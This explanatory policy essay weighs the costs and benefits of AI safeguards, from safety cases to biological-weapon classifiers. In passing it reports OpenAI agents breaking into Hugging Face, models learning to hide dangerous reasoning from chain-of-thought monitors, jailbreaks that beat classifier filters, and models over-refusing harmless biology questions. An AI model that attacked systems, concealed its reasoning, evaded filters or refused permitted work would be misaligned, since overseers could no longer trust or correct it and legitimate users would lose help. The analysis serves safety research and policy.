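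According to RAND's summary, an earlier report by Brian Jackson and David Frelinger, *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters* (2025), examines what must be true for the benefits of prevention, mitigation and response to justify their costs. Prevention lowers the probability of a disaster, whereas mitigation and response lower the loss if it happens. If the $1tn loss has a 2% chance, a $10bn prevention programme breaks even by lowering that chance to 1%, and a $10bn response programme breaks even by halving the loss to $500bn. The response programme may work whatever caused the disaster, but it is worth nothing against extinction because nobody would be left to respond.

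Disasters short of extinction vary widely in cost. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, notes that the 2025 report modelled AI disasters on past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters, with costs ranging from millions of dollars to billions or more. Each would be far smaller than a national catastrophe, though together many of them could cost a very large sum. In a break-even analysis, an error in the estimated loss from a disaster matters as much as an error in the estimated cost of the safeguard. If the disaster would cost $100bn instead of $1tn, the $10bn programme has to cut its probability by ten percentage points instead of one to break even.

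Insurers could help with this part of the calculation. The United States government supports the market for terrorism insurance and has for years required insurers to price hypothetical attacks. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, proposes that the government do the same for the most severe AI risks. Officials might describe a cyberattack that shuts down a region's hospitals and payment systems for two weeks, and ask each insurer what it would have to pay.

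The proposal is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to know how likely the attack is. Insurers can estimate claims under a stated scenario much better than they can guess its probability. But they would count only insured losses. If they reported $200bn in claims and policies covered a quarter of the damage, the full loss would be $800bn, and the $10bn programme would need to cut the probability of the attack by 1.25 percentage points to justify its cost. An analyst who mistakenly used the $200bn figure would require a cut of five points. The method would also help little with extinction, or with harms that no policy covers, such as lost political freedom.

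### Planning for the worst case

Some people would give up on probabilities and protect against the worst outcome. The mild form of the precautionary principle allows governments to act against a serious threat before they have proof. Few people object to that, but it doesn't tell a government how much to do. The strong form forbids any activity that might cause serious harm until someone shows it to be safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form forbids everything, including the precautions. For example, allowing a risky medical AI system and banning it could both lead to deaths, so the strong form would forbid both.

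Maximin is a more precise rule that requires choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In an invented example, a government can do nothing, pay for a $10bn programme that reduces a $1tn loss by 30%, or ban a technology that would otherwise bring $600bn in benefits.

| | Result if the technology is dangerous | Result if it is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −$1,000bn | $0 |
| Programme | −$710bn | −$10bn |
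| Ban | −$600bn | −$600bn |

Maximin selects the ban because its worst case is a loss of $600bn, compared with $710bn for the programme and $1tn for doing nothing. It would select the ban even if the chance of danger were one in a million. By expected value, doing nothing is best if that chance is below about 3%, the programme is best between there and 84%, and the ban is best only above 84%. Ignoring probabilities can therefore be very expensive when people know them even roughly.

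In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein concludes that the maximin rule is usually a bad one for regulators but makes sense in some cases, such as when officials can't assign probabilities to the outcomes and the worst outcome is catastrophic. Even then, he sees a problem if avoiding the worst case is very costly or means giving up very large gains. He points out that a new technology may offer a small or unknown chance of a "miracle", which is a reason for caution about regulating it, just as a small chance of disaster is a reason for caution about the technology.

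For AI, this leaves maximin a narrow role. Officials rarely know so little that they would treat a 1 in 2 chance and a 1 in a million chance alike, and AI's possible gains are large. The rule is more useful for choosing between safeguards of similar cost. If two filters each cost $20m a year, and nobody can say which kind of attack is more likely, a developer can reasonably buy the one that guards against the deadlier kind.

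### Measures that pay off either way

A less drastic approach is to compare the regret that each option could cause, meaning the gap between its result and the best result available in the same situation. If the technology in the table turns out to be dangerous, the ban would have been best, so the regret is $400bn for doing nothing and $110bn for the programme. If it turns out to be safe, doing nothing would have been best, so the regret is $10bn for the programme and $600bn for the ban. The programme is never the best choice in hindsight, but its greatest possible regret is $110bn, compared with $400bn for doing nothing and $600bn for the ban.

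Several policy proposals rest on this idea. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, addresses the automation of AI research, which could speed up AI progress and bring severe risks. They aren't certain that slowing such research would do more good than harm, so they look for measures that cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research and its risks prove unlikely. They also want the measures to target only work that could cause serious and irreversible harm, interfere as little as possible with the use of existing AI, and avoid penalising the more careful developers and countries. Finally, they say nobody should be able to misuse a new regulatory body, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

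They count 23 low-regret measures, including more transparency about automated research and more expertise within government. Most of these would be useful under many assumptions. Extending America's lead over China is a less obvious case. They recommend it because it would give more time to manage risks, but the policy could cause a lot of regret if a larger lead pushed China to take more risks to catch up. Whether a measure is low-regret depends on which futures an analyst includes, so critics should be able to add others.

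Resilience is a stronger candidate. Jackson (2026) expects damaging AI incidents to become a normal part of life, rather than AI leading to extinction or universal abundance. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another, because nobody can foresee how failures will combine. Jackson argues that a country that copes well with such accidents could eventually gain more from AI than the country that developed it first. His scenarios are hypothetical and all assume that AI brings large benefits, so they can't show how large this advantage would be. But the case for resilience doesn't depend on them, since a hospital with good backups recovers faster from a cyberattack whether or not the attacker used AI.

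Suppose a $10bn resilience programme would cut the cost of a $1tn AI disaster by 20%, or $200bn. If the programme had no other benefits, it would break even if the disaster had a 5% chance of happening. If it also saved $6bn from ordinary cyberattacks and power cuts, it would break even at a 2% chance. If those savings reached $10bn, it would cover its cost even if there were no risk from AI.

A search for low-regret measures tends to favour cheap ones, which may be too weak if the danger is real. The programme in the table leaves a $700bn loss in the dangerous case, so someone who thought that danger was very likely would be wrong to do nothing more.

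### Keeping options open

A government can also pay now for the ability to act later, when it knows more. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI research is on a path to a $200bn disaster. An international agreement to slow the research would prevent the disaster but cost $50bn in lost progress. Signing it today would be a mistake, since its expected benefit is only $20bn. But the government expects to learn within two years whether the danger is real. If it is, the government could sign then, as long as inspectors have the tools to catch cheating. Those tools cost $1bn and take two years to develop, so work on them would have to start now for them to be ready in time.

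If the danger is real, the agreement is worth $150bn net of its cost. A 10% chance of needing the agreement makes the tools worth $15bn, fifteen times their price. They would break even if that chance were 0.7%. Economists call the $15bn an option value, and it comes entirely from the chance to learn before deciding. If the government learned nothing in two years, it would still decline to sign, and the tools would be worthless.

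Fist and colleagues use this reasoning for several proposals. They recommend work on technology for verifying agreements between countries that don't trust each other, and diplomacy that would make cooperation possible later. Without preparation now, they say, their preferred way of slowing research would be impossible. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) similarly urges national security leaders to be ready to adapt their plans, whether they expect much or little from AI.

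The value of an option depends on a warning arriving in time. If disaster came before any clear evidence in half of the dangerous cases, the tools would be worth $7.5bn instead of $15bn. Officials also have to use the option. A company that profits from the research will dispute the evidence, and officials who find the first warning ambiguous may wait for a second. If they would act on only one real warning in ten, the tools' value falls further, to $750m, which is less than they cost.

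An irreversible choice removes the option to respond to later evidence. A developer that serves a model from its own computers can add a filter next year if the model proves more dangerous than expected, but it can't add one to copies that people have already downloaded. Suppose publishing a model's weights would bring $30m more in benefits than serving it with restricted access, and there is a 5% chance that someone will discover a dangerous use that causes $1bn of harm. The expected harm is $50m. If a later filter could prevent 80% of the harm, keeping the ability to add one is worth $40m, which is more than the $30m gained by publishing. If the filter could prevent only half, that ability is worth $25m, and the developer should publish.

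## What must a detailed analysis of one safeguard contain?

An analysis of one safeguard needs ten parts. Leaving out any of them can reverse the verdict, even if the rest of the analysis is right.

### From the exact measure to the review date

The analyst first has to say exactly what the measure is and how strong it is. A developer can set a filter to block only flagrant requests or anything faintly suspicious, so "a filter" isn't specific enough. Suppose filter A at its normal setting prevents $40m of expected loss for $20m a year. A stricter setting prevents $46m but costs $35m, because it blocks many more harmless questions. The stricter version as a whole passes the basic test, but the extra strictness fails it, as filter B did, because the additional $15m prevents only $6m more in expected loss.

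Without a threat model, the analyst may test the safeguard against the wrong danger. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* recounts how OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. A filter that blocked every dangerous request from customers would not have stopped that attack, because no customer had asked for it. The baseline matters just as much. Filter A was worth either $40m or nothing, depending on which other models attackers could use once it blocked them.

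Evidence that a safeguard works has to include attempts to defeat it. A filter may block 99% of a fixed list of harmful requests because its developer trained it on similar ones, but a determined attacker can reword a request until it gets through. OpenAI tests its sandboxes by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or contact agents they should be isolated from. The analysis should also give the number of attempts. If 100 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Attempts by one team are rarely independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

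The analysis must include the safeguard's costs, because otherwise every safeguard that works at all looks worth having. It must also identify who bears them, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a developer will adopt the safeguard voluntarily. Filter A, for example, left society $20m better off but lost its developer $4m.

An analysis should cover damage to other safeguards as well as displacement, which can cancel a safeguard's benefit. For example, developers monitor many models by reading their chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it answers. A developer might penalise dangerous thoughts during training to make a model safer, but the model could learn to stop writing them down, and monitoring would then miss them. OpenAI therefore recommends that automated graders not see the reasoning, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make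 training AI models safer*. An analyst who measured only the drop in dangerous thoughts would wrongly conclude that the penalty had worked, even though it had made monitoring less effective.

A safeguard can also pass the basic test and still be the wrong choice. Suppose the developer can run only one of three filters:

| | Benefit | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple filter | $30m | $5m | +$25m |
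| Filter A | $40m | $20m | +$20m |
| Elaborate filter | $70m | $40m | +$30m |

An analyst who considered only A would approve it, although both alternatives are better. The elaborate filter is the best choice despite having the lowest ratio of benefit to cost. The analyst also has to check for overlap with existing safeguards, since filter B could be worth $30m by itself but only $10m if A is already in place.

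The analysis needs a range for each input, because single figures don't show how easily the verdict could change. It also needs to state which assumption would reverse the verdict, and to vary the inputs together as well as one at a time. If the catastrophe cost 30% less than expected, or filter A were 30% less effective, the filter would still prevent $28m of loss. If both happened, it would prevent $19.6m, slightly less than it costs.

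The last part is a date or event that triggers a review. Without one, a developer may go on paying for a filter that attackers have learned to evade, or relying on tests of a model it has since changed. In an example from *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), a new assessment is due once further training, or better prompting and supporting software, has used up a safety margin. The margin for prompting and software is one year of expected improvement. Events are often better triggers than dates, because a model can change a lot between annual reviews.

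### Safety cases

Buhl and colleagues wrote that example for a safety case, a document in which a developer argues step by step, from evidence, that using its system in a particular way carries acceptably little risk. Safety cases spread after industrial accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, when critics complained that fixed design rules didn't make companies assess their systems' safety comprehensively.

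A safety case has four components. The scope describes the system and how people will use it, the objectives set the required level of safety, and the arguments explain why the evidence shows that the system meets those objectives. Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. In Buhl and colleagues' illustration, the objective is to keep the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below 1 in 10 million a year. The developer argues that its model isn't capable enough to cause such an event.

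None of the four components covers costs or alternatives. Suppose the $10bn catastrophe in the opening example would kill 1,000 people. Its annual chance is 0.6% with filter A and 0.5% with both filters, so the model misses that objective by a factor of 60,000 with filter A and 50,000 with both. The developer would learn that it shouldn't release the model with filter A alone or with both filters, but not whether adding filter B is worth $20m. A much safer model could meet the objective with or without a useless filter, and its safety case wouldn't have to show that the filter was useless.

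Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, though there is little empirical evidence. Critics say safety cases can give false assurance because good ones are very hard to write and review.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigor of those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, describes how the process would work. After the training team makes its case, another employee looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent report, and the team has to respond. Senior research and safety leaders review the case, and each can veto the run. If nobody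 acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. The company also needs a plan for pausing every affected run if, for example, a new security flaw invalidates the case.

The dissent report is a good way to find the assumption that would reverse a verdict, though its writer works for the same company. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment, and none of their main headings concerns the cost of a safeguard. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi praises the list but doubts that following all of it would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. His doubt fits Buhl and colleagues' definition, under which a checklist of good practices isn't a safety case until someone explains why following it makes the system safe enough.

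By November OpenAI was using safety cases, and it said its new requirements were slowing releases. An analysis of those requirements would have to count that delay against them. OpenAI's leaders have since proposed that every company show adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a set capability threshold, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They did not specify who would enforce this.

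### Impact assessments and safeguard principles

A regulatory impact assessment, a government agency's estimate of what a proposed rule would do, fills the main gaps in a safety case. American federal agencies follow Circular A-4, guidance from the White House budget office that calls for a baseline, a comparison of alternatives, and estimates of costs and benefits, with separate estimates for a rule's distinct provisions.

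But agencies developed these methods largely for hazards such as pollution, which don't adapt to get around controls. The guidance doesn't tell agencies to hire people to try to break a filter, so an agency could multiply a vendor's claimed blocking rate by the expected loss and report a benefit that disappears when attackers adapt. Agencies also struggle with benefits they can't express in dollars, as California's did with its rules on automated decision-making.

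The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse cover whether protection is sufficient but not what it costs. Developers who follow them state what the safeguards must achieve, describe the safeguards, gather evidence that they are sufficient, plan further assessment after release, and justify the conclusion. A developer that did this well would have much of the evidence it needs to estimate p₁, the chance of harm with the safeguards in place. But it could satisfy the principles with a filter that costs ten times as much as an equally good one.

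| Part of the analysis | Safety case | Impact assessment | UK safeguard principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact measure and its strength | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Threat model | Yes | Seldom in detail | Yes |
| Baseline | Optional | Yes | Optional |
| Evidence, including attempts to defeat the measure | Yes | Seldom includes attacks | Yes |
| Costs and who bears them | No | Yes | No |
| Displacement and side effects | Only effects on the system's own safety | Yes, if the agency foresees them | Seldom |
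| Alternatives | No | Yes | No |
| Overlap with existing safeguards | Judges the layers together | Partly | Judges the layers together |
| Ranges and the assumption that would reverse the verdict | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Date or event for review | Yes | Often missing | Yes |

An analyst could get most of the ten parts by combining an impact assessment's treatment of costs with the attack tests in the British principles. Neither document would give the value of each layer, which requires testing the system with and without that layer.

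### How developers' frameworks score

Developers could record this kind of reasoning in their safety frameworks, but few do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% means a framework doesn't mention a practice, and 100% means it meets the highest standard. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers assigned the initial scores, and two others reviewed them all.

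Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. A framework that matched the best score on every criterion would reach 51%.

| Area | Median | Best scores combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% |

Developers could gain less by copying each other in risk analysis, the area closest to the basic test, than in any other area. One passage in the paper puts the best combined score for risk analysis at 30%. No framework states an acceptable level of risk as both a probability and a severity. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it gives no acceptable probability. No developer scored above 10% for setting measurable standards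 for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks, and none scored above 25% for showing that those safeguards meet the developer's own thresholds.

Developers also scored close to zero on looking for unidentified kinds of risk. For measures against loss of control, the median score was 6%. Scores for review schedules varied more. Seven of the twelve developers scored 10% or less, while Anthropic scored 100% for tying its tests to both fixed intervals and increases in computing. The South Korean developer Naver promised to test every three months or whenever performance rose sixfold.

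Vague promises also weaken enforcement. California can fine a large developer up to $1m each time it violates its own framework, but it is hard to prove that a developer broke a promise to reduce risk "as appropriate".

These scores measure what developers promise in writing, which may differ from what they do. xAI promised to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model. The scoring also gives a framework credit for having a threshold, even one that is far too high. The criteria come from an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos, one of the researchers, and others. Their organisation, SaferAI, also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic's score predates the 2026 rewrite of its framework. The finding that the frameworks lack measurable standards for filters depends least on the scorers' judgment, because anyone can check it in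 the texts. None of the four areas is about cost, so a framework could score well while requiring safeguards that aren't worth their cost.

### How much analysis is enough?

A full analysis can take months, and it is worth doing only if it might change the decision. Suppose a $20m measure is equally likely to bring a benefit of $60m or $5m. Adopting it without further study nets $12.5m on average. A developer that knew the benefit in advance would adopt the measure only if the benefit were $60m. It would net $40m half the time and nothing otherwise, which averages $20m. A study that reveals the benefit is therefore worth at most the $7.5m difference, which economists call the value of information.

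Real studies make mistakes, and a study's value falls quickly as its error rate rises. If a study is right 80% of the time, following it nets $14.5m on average, only $2m more than deciding without it. A study must be right more than about 73% of the time to be worth paying for. At 70%, it is worth nothing, because the measure would still have a positive expected net benefit after a discouraging result, and the developer should therefore adopt it whatever the study finds.

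Even a perfect study is useless if every plausible answer leads to the same decision. If the measure is worth adopting whether it brings $60m or $25m, the developer should adopt it without working out which figure is right. It is usually best to start with a rough analysis of all ten parts, then study more closely whichever input could reverse the decision.

If a safeguard does no harm, learning its benefit is never worth more to a developer than the safeguard costs. If the developer was going to adopt the safeguard, a study can save at most that cost. If the developer was going to reject it, the expected benefit was already below the cost, and a study can't recover more than that benefit. A study can be worth more in total if several developers face the same decision. If a safeguard would cost each of four developers $7.5m, they could together justify spending up to $30m on a study that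 none of them should fund alone, which is a good reason for a public institute to pay for it.

Waiting for results also has a cost. If the figures above are annual and a perfect study takes three months, a developer that waits for the results nets $15m in the first year, only $2.5m more than if it adopted the measure without a study. If it runs the measure during the study and can cancel without penalty, it nets about $18.1m.

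### Why outsiders should check the analysis

A developer that wants to avoid buying a safeguard can make its benefit look much smaller by lowering each input a little. Suppose it uses figures a fifth below its best estimates for the number of attacks, their chance of success and the share of the risk that filter A removes. The filter's estimated benefit then falls from $40m to about $20m (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), and the developer can call it barely worth buying. A reviewer who sees only the final figure can't detect this, so reviewers need the inputs and the test records.

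Few frameworks provide for such a reviewer. Stelling and colleagues found that only OpenAI and G42 described a process for outsiders to verify safeguards against misuse, and both left it optional. All twelve developers scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the four organisations that would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. Such a review is useful because an analyst who relies on a poor test will misestimate a safeguard's benefit, however careful the rest of the analysis is.

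Apollo's assessment of OpenAI shows what outside checking involves. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people will spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

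Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak to and, in many cases, approves the assessors' staff. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. The choice of interviewees is a more serious problem than the redactions, because Apollo can tell readers that a passage is missing but not what an engineer would have said in an interview it never held.

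Assessors also need enough time. Mother Jones reports that outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, although they considered the agents' judgment significantly worse than human researchers'.

Outside assessors can have a stake in the result too. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5bn and that Goodfire declined. An assessor that hopes for more work from a developer has a reason to soften its findings, so its contract should protect its right to publish unfavorable ones.

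Employees must also feel free to talk to assessors. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned that their dismissal from OpenAI had made former colleagues afraid to work as openly as before. All three had worked on safety, and Wang had co-led the company's safety case programme. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI replied that they had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that it hadn't dismissed them for raising concerns. Whichever account is right, written rules on what employees may tell assessors would make such disputes less likely.

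Some checks don't require access to the company. For example, anyone with an account can check a filter's rate of false refusals by running a test like SecureBio's on harmless questions. By contrast, InfoCom reports that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures on its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, because the figures come from the company's internal code.

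## Are filters against help with biological weapons worth their cost?

Several AI developers run classifiers that check requests and answers for help with biological weapons. To judge whether this is worthwhile, suppose that every developer of a closed frontier model (one available only through the developer's servers) screens every conversation with classifiers that block help with the most dangerous biology and let other questions through. Without the classifiers, only the models' training would make them refuse. The main threat is a person or small group that wants to start an epidemic but lacks the skill to do so without help.

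### What experts expect

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic, by accident or attack, with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Participants gave one forecast without conditions and others that assumed particular AI abilities or safeguards.

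| Assumption | Median expert's annual chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with three safeguards in place | 0.4% |

The three safeguards were protection against jailbreaks, a rule that frontier models must have closed weights, and compulsory screening of DNA orders. Together they cut the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, a fall of 0.85 percentage points. The 1.5% belongs to a different scenario, so the fall should not be measured from it. Filters account for only part of the fall, because the rule on closed weights matters a lot too. It removes the unfiltered models that blocked attackers could otherwise turn to.

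The 0.3% is the experts' overall forecast for 2028, so it includes whatever they expected AI to contribute by then. Most of them thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

Taken literally, that result would put the annual risk at 1.5%. But the institute later surveyed 77 other forecasters and experts, and their median estimate was again 0.3%, even though o3 had passed the test by then. Their question was slightly broader and also counted outbreaks that caused $1tn in damage. The comparison is rough because the panels differed, but it suggests that the experts in the earlier survey gave the test score more weight than they or their colleagues would once a model had achieved it.

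*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the annual chance that lone attackers or very small groups cause an epidemic. This chance rises from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI lets an extra 10% of science graduates make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps them plan an attack. That would mean 12,000 more expected deaths a year, a loss of about $100bn. Six experts and five forecasters who reviewed the work gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%. All these figures assume that nobody adds safeguards.

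Righetti's 90% range for the higher figure is 0.15% to 13%, so its low end is no higher than the central estimate without such AI. Righetti also worked on the expert survey and used its data, so the two sets of estimates aren't independent.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

The early experiments reviewed in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) found little sign that AI helped. None of those that compared AI with ordinary internet access had shown a statistically significant benefit, and the largest had 100 participants. These studies tested whether people could find information or write a plan, but the paper points out that an attacker must also get materials, do the laboratory work and release the result.

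*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help novices do actual laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and several AI models from the summer of 2025. The novices had eight weeks, all the materials they needed and very little instruction. The researchers registered their analysis plan before they knew who had been in which group, and independent judges assessed the results.

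In the group with AI, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without it. Filters can't explain this result, because the researchers used versions of some of the models without their biosecurity safeguards.

But those percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, the true effect of AI could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 7, which would double the novices' success rate. So the trial is decent evidence that mid-2025 models didn't transform what novices could do, but weak evidence that they didn't help at all. The group with AI also seems to have done somewhat better on some individual steps.

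The result surprised most of the 77 people in the institute's later survey. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median respondent had expected 12% of novices to succeed without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk of an epidemic, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

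Parry and colleagues also asked respondents what a future trial would imply about the risk. If 25% of novices succeeded with newer models and 5% succeeded without them, the median estimate of the risk would be 0.7%. Respondents didn't expect that result soon, predicting that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. Those predictions may be too low, because forecasters in the earlier survey had badly underestimated how fast models would improve on tests.

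The trial's main weakness now is its age. Developers have released several generations of models since the summer of 2025, so it can't show how much the newer ones help. It also didn't test people with some laboratory training, who may gain more from good advice than beginners do.

Developers have to decide before such trials are available. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, while CB-2 covers help for experts with new ones. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) summarises Anthropic's judgment of Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026. Anthropic thought the model could plausibly give the help described in CB-1, so it applied the matching protections, but judged that the model didn't cross CB-2. OpenAI likewise kept GPT-5.5 in its "High" category for biology.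 Google placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below its own critical level but still added precautions.

None of this contradicts the trial. "Could plausibly help" is a much lower standard than "has been shown to help", and a developer that waited for proof would release several models before getting it.

### How well the filters work

Anthropic has published more about its biological and chemical filters than about most of its safeguards. Its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains the original design. Anthropic wrote principles separating allowed from forbidden content and used Claude to generate many examples of each. It then trained two classifiers on these examples, one to check requests and one to check answers.

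Anthropic tried 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without the classifiers. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, stopping about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. They also increased computing by 23.7%. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations, a difference small enough to be chance.

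A fixed list of prompts is an easy test, so Anthropic also paid people to break the filters. A prototype withstood 183 people who spent over 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, but it refused too many harmless questions to be practical. The company then put an improved version online for a week. It held for five days, but four people eventually got answers to all eight test questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

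The public test was harder on the filters than real use in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged during the week-long test, although in normal operation it could investigate suspicious accounts and fix weaknesses. However, a real attacker may have a year rather than a week.

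*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that needs far less computing. A very light check reads the model's internal calculations while it writes, and sends suspicious conversations to a stronger classifier that looks at the request and the answer together. Running that kind of classifier on every conversation would have raised computing by 50%. The light check can be oversensitive without annoying users, because it only passes conversations on and doesn't refuse them.

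| | Original version | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Effect on harmless requests | Refusals rose by 0.38 points | 0.05% refused |
| Test by people | One universal jailbreak in a week-long public test | No universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that testers made 198,000 attempts to get past the company's newer filters and found one serious weakness. Some methods of getting past filters also lowered the model's score on a test of advanced science questions, from 74% to as low as 32%. An attacker who gets through may therefore get worse advice than an honest user, though Anthropic warns that other methods might weaken the model less.

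All these figures come from the company that built the filters. They measure how often attacks succeed, but a single universal jailbreak that spreads online would matter more than thousands of failed attempts. It seems fair to assume the successor would keep well over half of unskilled attackers from getting sustained help, but not 95%.

### The burden on biologists

The 0.05% refusal rate is an average over all conversations, most of which have nothing to do with biology. As with Fable 5, the refusals mainly affect people who ask about viruses for their work.

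BioTIER has 398 prompts that a model should refuse to answer for the general public, in addition to the 144 harmless prompts mentioned earlier. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the risky prompts, more than any of the other 51 models, but it also refused 23.7% of the harmless ones. Most models answered over 98% of the harmless prompts, but many of those models also answered most of the risky ones.

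Anthropic's mistakes were concentrated among harmless questions close to dangerous topics. A virologist will ask such questions much more often than the average user, or even the average biologist. The benchmark can't separate the effect of the filters from that of the model's own training, so some of these mistakes might remain if Anthropic switched its filters off.

Google's experience suggests that a filter can be more precise. When Marshall and colleagues first tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in the spring, it refused 45.5% of the risky prompts. By July it refused 73.5%, while its results on harmless prompts had changed by no more than about two points. Nearly all of its refusals now came from Google's servers rather than the model itself. The refusal rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 67.2% to 52.3%, although the model's name stayed the same. A single evaluation of a filter could therefore be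 badly wrong a year later.

Marshall and colleagues propose sorting biological knowledge into three groups. The general public would get no help with a very small set of topics that could contribute to a catastrophe. Scientists with verified identities and institutional oversight could get help with ordinary dual-use research, meaning legitimate work that someone could also misuse. Everything else would be open to everyone.

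This is much better than blocking almost all biology, as Anthropic's Fable 5 did at its launch, but it isn't easy to run. Scientists may share passwords, institutions differ in how closely they supervise people, and an identity check doesn't show what someone intends to do.

### Unfiltered models and DNA orders

The best filters protect only the models they run on. DeepSeek-V3.1, whose weights anyone can download, answered 379 of the 398 risky prompts. Adding five more models raised the total to only 388, so an attacker has little need to try other models. The strictest open-weight model in the test refused fewer than half of the prompts, and skilled users can usually remove such refusals.

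The benchmark records only whether a model gives a substantive answer, not whether the answer is right, so this result doesn't show that filters are useless. An attacker who moves from a guarded model to a weaker unguarded one gets answers to more questions but may get worse advice. Marshall and colleagues cite an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that open models trail the best closed ones by four months. If that holds for biology, filters mostly delay attackers.

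The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) notes that the right safeguards may depend on how a developer makes a model available. For an open model, the developer has to act before release, for example by leaving hazardous material out of the training data.

Screening DNA orders is an alternative that works whichever model an attacker uses. Companies that make DNA check what was ordered and who ordered it before they fill the order. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, proposes that the United States require this for every order longer than 50 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA. Private buyers would face the same checks as everyone else, and companies would have to report any customer who failed.

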